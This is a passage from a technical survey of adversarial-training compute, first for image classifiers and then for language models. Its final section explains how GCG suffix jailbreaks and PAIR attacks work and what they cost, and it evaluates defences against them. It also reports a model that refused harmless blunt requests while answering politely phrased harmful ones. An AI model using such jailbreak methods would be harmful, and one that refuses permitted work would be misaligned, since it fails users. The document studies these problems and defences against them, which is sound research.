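| BulletTrain, TRADES loss | 2 | 213 → 62 | 82.79% → 82.63% | 48.82% → 48.50% |
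| N-FGSM | 6 | 36 → 24 | 83.59% → 83.67% | 43.60% → 43.29% |
| TDAT | 6 | 58 → 42 | 83.17% → 83.41% | 46.81% → 46.51% |

Without packing, all three selective methods took longer than the training they were meant to speed up. DBAC added 3% to the time for PGD-10, probably because it has to split and recombine each batch. BulletTrain added 7% with the PGD loss and 15% with TRADES. It has to score the images, and if it also runs a short attack on robust examples, that attack is a separate call with its own overhead. BulletTrain's slowdown with the PGD loss was larger on other datasets, at 24% on CIFAR-100, 27% on Tiny ImageNet and 45% on Jannis, a tabular dataset.

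Packing alone cut full PGD-10 training to 47 minutes. This was faster than packed BulletTrain at the recommended setting, and robust accuracy was 1.8 points higher, though clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Packed PGD-10 also matched the robust accuracy of unpacked TDAT in less time, despite taking ten attack steps instead of one. It does the same amount of arithmetic as ordinary PGD-10, so the whole speedup comes from using the GPUs better.

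One-step methods gain less from packing because attacks take up a smaller share of their running time. If an attack takes as long as an update, the formula limits the speedup for N-FGSM to a factor of 2. The measured speedup was a factor of 1.5.

### What packing costs in accuracy

The attack perturbs all *b* batches using the same weights, so the last batch trains on perturbations that are *b* − 1 updates old. These older adversarial examples still fool a network that has changed only a little, which is why packing six batches together did not measurably reduce PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10.

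The harm grows with the number of batches packed together. BulletTrain attacks few images from each batch, so the same packing size covers more batches and the examples are staler.

| Packing size *e* (BulletTrain, PGD loss) | Average batches per call | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No packing | 1.0 | 45.58% | 173 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 45.21% | 88 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 45.01% | 58 |
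| 4 | 9.6 | 44.60% | 44 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 44.08% | 38 |

Most of the time saving comes from packing the first five or six batches together, and robust accuracy keeps falling as more are added, so there is little reason to pack more. On CIFAR-100, all seven methods lost 0.3 to 0.8 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the recommended settings. Each loss is small enough to be chance, but seven in the same direction suggest that staleness does lower robust accuracy.

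Packing more batches into an attack call than the overhead throughput adds staleness without saving time. On Tiny ImageNet, where the overhead throughput is 2, training with DBAC's own rule of five batches per call took 196 minutes and reached 14.39% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training with Attack Rider, which packed an average of 3.2 batches per call, took 195 minutes and reached 15.11%.

Dividing the packed images back into small batches matters more than shuffling them. When Zhan and colleagues made one large update instead of *b* small ones, PGD-10 took 32 minutes instead of 47, but robust accuracy fell from 46.77% to 42.58%. The other six methods lost between 3.3 and 5.9 points. The network gets far fewer updates, and a higher learning rate might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

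Skipping the shuffle lowered BulletTrain's robust accuracy by 1.8 points with the PGD loss and 5.0 with the TRADES loss. This is probably because BulletTrain's images come out of the attack sorted by type, so some batches would consist mostly of easy images and others mostly of hard ones. For the other five methods, robust accuracy changed by less than half a point, and for two of them it rose slightly, although Zhan and colleagues describe a significant drop in general.

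### When selection does save time

BulletTrain's original experiments used a Wide ResNet-34-10 on a single GPU, a set-up much like the one where Zhan and colleagues measured an overhead throughput of 16 images. BulletTrain gives about 36 images in each batch of 128 the full attack, so even the smaller attack keeps such a GPU busy. Hua and colleagues predicted the speed-up over TRADES from the share of images in each group and the number of attack steps:

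$$\frac{10+1}{0.28\times 10 + 0.54\times 2 + 0.18\times 0 + 1} \approx 2.3$$

The measured factor was 2.2, so a run that had taken 44.78 hours took about 20.

Hua and colleagues' formula describes a fully occupied GPU, where time is proportional to the number of images. They say it assumes unlimited parallel hardware, but on such hardware attacking fewer images would save no time, because ten consecutive steps would take equally long for 36 images or 128.

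The prediction was also less accurate for shorter attacks. When every attack in TRADES was cut to four steps, the predicted and measured speed-ups were both 2.2. With two steps, the predicted speed-up was 3.7 and the measured one was 3.0. With one step, the predicted speed-up was 5.5 and the measured one was 3.7. As attacks get shorter, the update and other fixed work take up a larger share of the run.

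A large batch can fill a GPU, just as a large network can. If four RTX 6000 GPUs can attack 768 images with a ResNet-18 before the time rises, a batch of 3,072 has an overhead throughput of 0.25, and attacking a quarter of it should take a quarter of the time. Zhan and colleagues point out that the leading models on RobustBench already use large networks and large batches, which plentiful generated images make possible, so packing would not help them much. Selection should shorten their training, which is worthwhile if the loss in robustness is acceptable.

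Packing creates a large attack batch, which can make selection worthwhile again. On Tiny ImageNet with a packing size of 2, BulletTrain with the PGD loss took 153 minutes, while full PGD training took 228. On CoverType, a larger tabular dataset, packed BulletTrain took 40 minutes and packed PGD training took 68. On Tiny ImageNet, BulletTrain's clean accuracy was about 5 points higher than full training's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 12.03%, compared with 15.90% for full training.

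### Do more GPUs help?

Adding GPUs shortens adversarial training, but it also reduces the time saved by switching to an attack that needs less computation. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained a ResNet-50 against ℓ2 attacks on two and on eight V100 GPUs. They kept the total batch at 256 images, so each GPU had 128 images in the two-GPU runs and 32 in the eight-GPU runs. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 150 epochs.

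| Training method | Hours on 2 GPUs | Hours on 8 GPUs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One-step PGD | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Using four times as many GPUs made training at most three times as fast. In separate timings on a single GPU, Goodwin and colleagues found diminishing returns from shrinking the batch, which is consistent with the fixed overhead. Training scaled better with larger images. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones and uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, one-step training time fell from 39.8 hours to 12.9, a speedup of 3.1 times.

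Adversarial training sped up more with extra GPUs than ordinary training did. Seven-step training took more than seven times as long as ordinary training on two GPUs, but about four times as long on eight, plausibly because GPUs need to exchange gradients only when they update the weights, so each can run the attack steps independently. Switching from seven steps to one cut training time by a factor of 3.1 on two GPUs and 2.7 on eight, although it cut the number of passes by a factor of 4.

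Spreading a batch over more GPUs and attacking only part of it both leave each GPU with fewer images to attack, so the two savings don't multiply. If each GPU has 32 images, attacking a quarter of them leaves only eight. This may have enlarged Attack Rider's speed-ups. Zhan and colleagues ran all their training on four GPUs, which leaves 32 images on each if the batch of 128 is divided evenly, and they note that more powerful set-ups have a longer fixed overhead. Some of the time saved by packing may have been time wasted by running a small network on four GPUs. Timing the same runs on one RTX 6000 would show how much of the saving came from this.

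## How much accuracy and robustness is given up?

When every method uses the same training recipe, the best one-step methods come within about half a point of full PGD training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and take about 40% as long to train. They lose between one and three points of clean accuracy. Some papers report no loss, or even a gain, but many of those results depend on how the methods were compared. A faster method can look better than it is if it trades robustness for clean accuracy, if the test attack is weak, or if the full PGD run used as the baseline went badly.

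### Moving along the trade-off

Training against a smaller perturbation budget raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy at the full budget, without saving any computation. Weak attacks can have the same effect, so higher clean accuracy alone is no evidence that a method that uses less compute is better. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) measured the effect of the budget by training a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five budgets and testing every model with PGD-20.

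| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Halving the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 6.5 points, a loss of about 1.5 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. This ratio rises at smaller budgets, reaching about 4 when the budget is cut from 2/255 to 1/255.

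These figures give a rough test for any cheap method. If it changes clean accuracy by Δ*c* points compared with full training, a mere change of budget would change robust accuracy by about

$$\Delta r \approx -1.47\,\Delta c$$

A method is useful only if it does better than this. The table below shows this test for the CIFAR-10 results that Zhan and colleagues measured before they packed several batches into one attack. Changes are in percentage points relative to full PGD-10 training.

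| Training method | Change in clean accuracy | Expected change in robust accuracy | Measured change (PGD-20 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BulletTrain, PGD loss | +1.80 | −2.6 | −0.67 |
| DBAC | +0.57 | −0.8 | −0.31 |
| N-FGSM | −1.17 | +1.7 | −3.42 |
| TDAT | −1.59 | +2.3 | +3.81 |

BulletTrain lost much less robustness than training with a smaller perturbation budget would have, so its higher clean accuracy seems to be a real improvement. N-FGSM was worse on both clean and robust accuracy, which a different budget can't explain. BulletTrain's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, where it gained 6.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.6 points of robust accuracy. Judging from Hou and Liu's CIFAR-100 models, getting the same gain from a smaller budget would have lowered robust accuracy by about 4.8 points.

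The test is approximate because the exchange rate comes from a different study with its own training settings. The rate may also be too low, since robust overfitting probably hurts the model trained at 8/255 most, and training that model better would make the line steeper. A study can avoid the problem by training its own full PGD baseline at two or three perturbation budgets and comparing methods at equal clean accuracy. The same precaution applies to new training losses. Hou and Liu cite a 2020 finding by Gowal and colleagues that plain adversarial training can match the trade-off of methods such as TRADES if its perturbation budget is adjusted.

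Drawing the budget at random during training also traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy at close to the exchange rate. In Hou and Liu's experiments, it gave 87.59% clean accuracy and 39.21% robust accuracy, about 1.3 points above what the exchange rate predicts. Their own method feeds the budget to the network as an extra input. With that input fixed at 8/255, the network reached almost the same clean accuracy as with random budgets, 87.44%, and about 6 points more robust accuracy, 45.16%. They also report 93.85% clean accuracy for the same network, but only when the input is set at test time to indicate that there is no attack.

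### One-step methods under equal conditions

Differences in networks, schedules and data make published results hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao therefore reimplement the methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they use each method to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs in batches of 128, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, cropping and flipping. No method may use extra or generated images. They set aside 1,000 training images for validation, keep the checkpoint that does best on them under PGD-10, and average the test results over three random seeds. For Tiny ImageNet, they use a closely related network and 2,000 validation images.

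Most of the 21 entries in the results are one-step methods. None uses attack schedules, selective attacks or pruned datasets, so those approaches still lack a common test. The table shows 12 of the entries, ordered by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD-50, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
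|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 |
| LIET (label information elimination) | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI (stored starting points) | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 |
| GAT | 85.10% | 53.81% | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% | 2,876 |
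| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 |
| Free | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 1,979 |
| Full PGD, no averaging | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 |
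| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% | 2,121 |

GAT adds a regularising term to the loss, and FGSM-RS-CS limits how abruptly the loss can change between epochs. SSAT is an earlier attempt to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

The choice of baseline determines whether N-FGSM appears to beat full PGD training. Averaging the weights raised full PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points and added 1% to the running time. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but they evidently left it out of one of the two PGD entries. N-FGSM appears to beat that entry by 3.4 points, but it loses to the other by 2.7.

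Several published gains shrink or disappear under these conditions. Shafahi and colleagues found that free training matched PGD-7 on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark, it matches full PGD training without averaging, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower, and it trails PGD training with averaging by 6 points under AutoAttack. Jia and colleagues' method of storing perturbations between epochs beat their PGD baseline by 0.3 points, but in the benchmark it is 0.6 points behind, with 2.6 points less clean accuracy.

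The ranking also changes with the dataset. NuAT comes second on CIFAR-10 and last on the other two datasets. GAT looks excellent by the trade-off test on CIFAR-10, where it gains 2.7 points of clean accuracy over averaged PGD training and loses only 0.3 points under PGD-20. On Tiny ImageNet, it gains 9.3 points of clean accuracy but loses 8.4 points under AutoAttack, which looks much more like an ordinary trade-off.

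LIET keeps its robustness best under AutoAttack, coming within 0.3 points of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy is 50.47% instead of 57.62%. FGSM-PGI loses only one point of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy there, so most users would probably prefer it. However, it needs more memory, using 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny ImageNet compared with 4.6 for LIET.

Pan and Yao worked on LIET and three more of the seven most robust entries on CIFAR-10. Those three start the attack from a perturbation shared by many images. The code is public, so others can check for favouritism.

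The benchmark's checkpoint selection also hides some failures. Plain FGSM training usually ends with no robustness, yet it scores 37.28% under AutoAttack because the validation test picks a checkpoint from before the collapse. That checkpoint must come from early in training, since its clean accuracy is only 69.17%. Without such a check, the method would produce a much worse model.

### What PGD testing misses

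Under gradient masking, a network still has adversarial examples, but its gradients no longer lead to them, so PGD fails and the network appears robust. One-step training is prone to this because its loss falls when a single gradient step becomes harmless.

The rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in very confident networks also masks gradients. For an image with correct class *y*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

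$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where *zᵢ* is the score of class *i* and *pᵢ* its predicted probability. When *p_y* is very close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest score and the third-highest:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

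Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a three-class network gives scores of 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is correct. The margin is 3, the network's confidence is about 95%, and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it pushes the confidence so close to 100% that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The DLR loss stays at −0.5.

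AutoAttack's PGD variants also adjust the step size. They start with a step size of twice the budget and, in a 100-step run, check progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stalled, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

Across 43 published models, Croce and Hein's most reliable fixed-step PGD attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Adaptive steps lowered the DLR figure to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. They also found that fixed-step PGD tends to level off after a few iterations, so a PGD-50 test isn't necessarily much stronger than PGD-20.

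Adding PGD steps would not have revealed SSAT's weakness. In the benchmark, its robust accuracy fell by less than a point when the number of steps rose from 10 to 50, and then by 13 points under AutoAttack.

ELLE, which encourages the loss to stay close to linear around each image, is an even clearer case. Its three CIFAR-10 runs averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If two of the runs were equally good, the third must have had about 3% robust accuracy. By the same calculation, that run would have had about 47% under PGD-10, 42% under PGD-20 and 37% under PGD-50. Pan and Yao selected checkpoints using PGD-10, so they would have had little reason to reject this one.

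Most methods show a smaller gap, but it can still reverse a ranking. LIET leads averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. In Zhan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the one-step method TDAT beats PGD-10 training by 3.8 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.1 under AutoAttack. TDAT's large apparent gain in the trade-off test above therefore came mostly from the choice of test attack. On CIFAR-100, TDAT leads by 2.8 points under PGD-20 and trails by 0.4 under AutoAttack.

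BulletTrain still uses ten attack steps on the examples it attacks fully. Its accuracy is 3.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, compared with 3.2 points for full training. This is only one comparison, but PGD tests may overstate robustness less for selective attacks than for one-step attacks.

AutoAttack takes far more computation than PGD. Its two PGD variants alone can need 1,000 passes per image, because one of them makes a separate 100-step run for each of nine wrong classes. For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that is as much computation as 18 epochs of PGD-10 training, although an evaluator can skip images once any attack has succeeded. Even so, Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not a sufficient one. Pan and Yao's results support this caution. On CIFAR-100, another attack lowered the accuracy of PGD training without averaging to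 20.81%, compared with 21.44% under AutoAttack.

### Stopping at the right epoch

Full PGD training often produces its best model well before the end of the run. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test data throughout training and compared its peak with the average over the last five epochs. The results here are for the ℓ∞ norm, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured with PGD-10.

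| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, and then robust overfitting set in. Stopping near the peak would save roughly a third of the computation needed to reach epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped again, and a larger share of a longer run.

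The accuracy gained by early stopping is as large as many published improvements. TRADES reported 56.6% robust accuracy against the same kind of attack, which most researchers viewed as a substantial advance on plain PGD training, but PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%. The TRADES result also depended on an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent algorithmic gains over PGD training.

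They also tried to prevent the decline instead of stopping training before it. Penalising large weights, cutting out parts of images and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled data gave higher peaks at some epochs, but the results varied greatly from one epoch to the next. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual, but their peaks were lower than with a sudden drop in the learning rate. This may partly explain why unaveraged PGD training scores 44.33% under AutoAttack in the benchmark, which uses a smooth schedule, but 46.72% in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

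Robust overfitting can make a lower-compute method look better than full training simply because the method trains less. For example, a method that finishes at 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no decline would be more than 4 points above the final full PGD model in the table, but almost 4 points below the best one. Dolatabadi and colleagues' coreset experiments had a similar problem, since halving the number of epochs improved the full-data run by more than 3 points.

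Finding the peak takes little extra computation. Testing 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 after each epoch adds about 2% to the computation of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10, and about 10% to that of one-step training. Saving the best checkpoint improves the model but doesn't shorten training if the run continues to the end. For example, Zhan and colleagues trained for all 120 epochs and then evaluated the best checkpoint, so their reported times may include unnecessary epochs.

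They also chose that checkpoint using the test images, as Rice and colleagues did in their comparison with TRADES. Picking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates accuracy a little. With 10,000 images and accuracy near 50%, one measurement has a standard error of half a percentage point, so the bias is probably small but comparable to the gaps between the leading fast methods. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids this bias.

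### Two studies with weak baselines

Ye et al. and Asante et al. both report that attacking a fraction of each batch gives higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than attacking every image, but their full PGD baselines are far below those in other recent work. All the models in this table are 18-layer ResNets trained at 8/255.

| Study | Epochs | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, full PGD | Robust accuracy, full PGD | Test attack |
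|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 120 | – | 84.76% | 49.95% | PGD-20 |
| Pan and Yao, no averaging | 100 | – | 85.35% | 46.31% | PGD-50 |
| Hou and Liu | 200 | 95.09% | 84.07% | 43.10% | PGD-20 |
| Ye and colleagues | Not given | 89.27% | 78.73% | 38.02% | PGD-40 |
| Asante and colleagues | Not given | 83.46% | 73.87% | 36.09% | PGD-50 |

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can't explain the last two rows, because both accuracies are low. Differences in the test attacks explain little of the 12 to 14 point gap between these baselines and Zhan and colleagues' result, since going from PGD-20 to PGD-50 lowered the robust accuracy of Pan and Yao's unaveraged PGD model by only 0.4 points. Asante and colleagues used a ResNet variant that applies normalisation and activation before each convolution, but it is about the same size as the standard ResNet that Ye and colleagues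 used. Both studies trained with the usual ten attack steps of 2/255.

Short training is the most likely cause of the lower accuracy in Asante and colleagues' case. Their ordinarily trained network is almost 12 points less accurate than Hou and Liu's, and a faulty attack can't explain that gap because ordinary training doesn't use one. They analysed snapshots from epochs 8, 12 and 16, and their full PGD run took 18.73 minutes, enough for 14 to 16 epochs at the speeds that Zhan and colleagues and Pan and Yao measured. This estimate is rough because the hardware differed, but it seems very unlikely that the run lasted 100 epochs.

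A short run can do better than 36%. Wong and colleagues reached about 45% in ten epochs of PGD-7 training with a cyclic learning rate. This took 17.5 minutes in 2020, slightly less than the full run in the later study by Asante and colleagues. Their learning-rate schedule was therefore probably a poor fit for so few epochs.

Ye and colleagues' baseline is harder to diagnose. Their full run took over four hours, but we can't tell whether that was long enough without knowing the GPU or the number of epochs. They don't mention random cropping or flipping, and leaving these out could lower both clean and robust accuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with ATTA, training without them lowered robust accuracy by about 9 points. Ye and colleagues' ordinarily trained network also kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, which suggests that the test was weak and that their models' true robustness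 may be even lower than reported.

These two studies show that selective attacks can beat a poorly trained PGD model. Margin selection reached 40.25% robust accuracy and AGAT 38.49%, both about 10 points or more below Zhan and colleagues' full training, and both had lower clean accuracy too. The gain from selective attacks may be real early in training. A network trained mostly on clean images has an easier task and could learn useful features sooner, as networks do when the attack starts late. That advantage could disappear once full training has run long enough.

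Longer runs by Losch and colleagues suggest that attacking only some of the images reduces robustness. They trained for 200 epochs and attacked only the fifth of the images with the highest entropy. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 10 points lower than with full adversarial training, while clean accuracy was 2 points higher. Margin selection or AGAT might do better, since Losch and colleagues used a different attack norm and selection rule.

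## Do these savings carry over to language models?

Several of these savings carry over to large language models, where they can be much larger than for image classifiers. One step of a standard attack on text takes about as much compute as 44 PGD steps on a network of the same size. The biggest saving comes from attacking the numbers that represent the text inside the model instead of the text itself. This cut the compute for a training run by a factor of about 200, and the resulting models also resisted attacks on real text. Most of the evidence on how compute grows with model size comes from small text classifiers.

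### Why attacks on text need more compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token with a different one. A common attack appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request that the model should refuse. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token suffixes.

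Gradients still help to narrow the search, but they are an unreliable guide to the effect of swapping one token for another, so the attack has to test many candidates. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, set out the cost of the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Each step uses one gradient to shortlist replacements, runs 128 candidate suffixes forwards through the model and keeps the best. Leaving out the compute for checking the model's answer, a step takes about

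$$(128 + 3)\times 2NL$$

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights, *L* is the number of tokens and 2*NL* is the compute for one forward run. The 3 covers the gradient. A PGD step takes one forward and one backward run, or 3 × 2*NL*, which gives the ratio of 44.

The compute per attack step grows in proportion to the model's size, and attacks on larger models can also need more steps. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG needed 20 trillion operations per request to succeed half the time against a model with 0.5 billion weights, and 400 trillion against one with 7 billion. Adversarial training has to run such attacks thousands of times.

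Researchers usually score these defences by attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model give a harmful answer or, for a classifier, a wrong one. A chat model can reach a rate of zero by refusing everything, so a fair test also has to measure how useful the model is and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

### Keeping a pool of attack prompts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reduced the cost with a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of attack prompts throughout training. It draws on free adversarial training, and its pool works much like the stored perturbations in ATTA. For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

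1. Draw some prompts from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with a few GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward and 5 backward runs for each adversarial example in R2D2, which matches five GCG steps with 512 candidates each. They estimate that a GCG attack from scratch takes hundreds of thousands of runs, so the pool cuts the number of runs by a factor of roughly 100. Even so, one weight update of a 7-billion-weight model took 26 minutes on an A100 GPU. At that speed, all 2,000 updates would take 36 days on one GPU.

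### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues used this idea in two training methods, CAT and CAPO. In both, the attack takes ten steps and can move each token's embedding by a Euclidean distance of 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.

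CAT minimises the loss

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Here *f* is the probability the model gives to an answer, *x* is a harmful request, *ŷ* a harmful answer and *y* a refusal. The attack chooses δ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The first two terms favour the refusal over the harmful answer under that attack. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with requests *x_u* and answers *y_u*, so it remains useful. R2D2 has the same three-part structure but uses token attacks.

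CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version *f₀* and minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The quantity *h* measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful answer to the refusal. With β = 0.25, the target for *h* is 2, so training stops raising the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer once they reach e², or about 7.4, times their value in the original model. This limit discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

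Xhonneux and colleagues compared the compute for the three methods.

| Training method | Runs per adversarial example | Updates | Batch size | Total runs | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,565 forward, 5 backward | 2,000 | 256 | 165,632,000 | 1,567.8 |
| CAT | 10 forward, 10 backward | 780 | 64 | 234,000 | 3.2 |
| CAPO | 10 forward, 10 backward | 360 | 64 | 552,960 | 3.2 |

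Their headline saving, a factor of 299, is the ratio of R2D2's total runs to CAPO's. CAPO's attack needs fewer runs, which accounts for a factor of 128.5, and the remaining factor of 2.3 comes mostly from CAPO's shorter training. The count treats forward and backward runs as equal. A backward run takes about twice as much compute as a forward run, and R2D2's runs are almost all forward, so the saving in compute is closer to a factor of 200.

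CAT used fewer runs than CAPO despite making more updates. It averaged 300 runs per update, but attacking all 64 examples in a batch would take 1,280. Most of each batch must therefore be ordinary conversation, which needs no attack.

### Does robustness to embedding attacks extend to real text?

A perturbed embedding generally matches no real token, so nobody could type it into a chat window. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore tested their models with attacks that used actual text, including GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

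CAT made every model trained with it more robust on average. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT training, compared with 40% after R2D2. PAIR still succeeded often on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. CAPO did better against PAIR, and Phi-3-mini trained with it resisted every attack in the main tests. But each test covered only 40 harmful requests, because GCG takes so much compute. No successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 7%.

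Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack gave no improvement in robustness, so the attacks were necessary. A single attack step worked about as well as ten but left the model slightly less useful. Using one step would cut an update from about 11 passes to 2, the same saving that FGSM offers for images. This one experiment doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting, which in image classifiers depended heavily on the attack's step size and budget.

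Xhonneux and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. These figures are consistent with a sample of only four models, so they are weak evidence that embedding attacks, which need less compute, can replace GCG in testing. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, by Fu and Wang (2026), offers a theoretical explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings helps against attacks made of real tokens.

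### How a model can seem useful while refusing harmless requests

Common tests of usefulness, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, leave out the chat template (the standard text that marks who is speaking in a conversation), while safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in a chat and still do well on MMLU.

Xhonneux and colleagues found this problem in the R2D2 model, which refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The model also answered harmful requests phrased politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse based on phrasing as well as content.

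To measure this, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and counted refusals. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer than the R2D2 model did, although CAT scored slightly lower than R2D2 on the standard usefulness tests. Both new methods can still overfit to the phrasing of their training data, because they use the same collection of harmful requests.

### Attacking hidden activations

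Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves the attack deeper into the network. It perturbs the hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write its objective for a classifier as

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\tilde H \in \mathcal{B}(H_l(x),\,\varepsilon)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\tilde H),\, y\big)$$

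where *H_l*(*x*) is the set of activations at layer *l*, and *H̃* is a perturbed version within a distance ε. The first term preserves clean accuracy and the second trains against the attack. The attack can start each pass at layer *l*, because the earlier layers' output doesn't change. With eight PGD steps, He and colleagues estimate that the attack takes about two-thirds of the compute.

They proposed two ways to reduce this further. The first freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

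$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix *R* picks out a few directions in activation space, and *W* and *b* set new values along them. The correction has about 0.01% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. It has to cover every token the attacker can change, because attention carries the effect of an attack from one token to the next. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when only the last token was corrected and 26% when the last 20 were.

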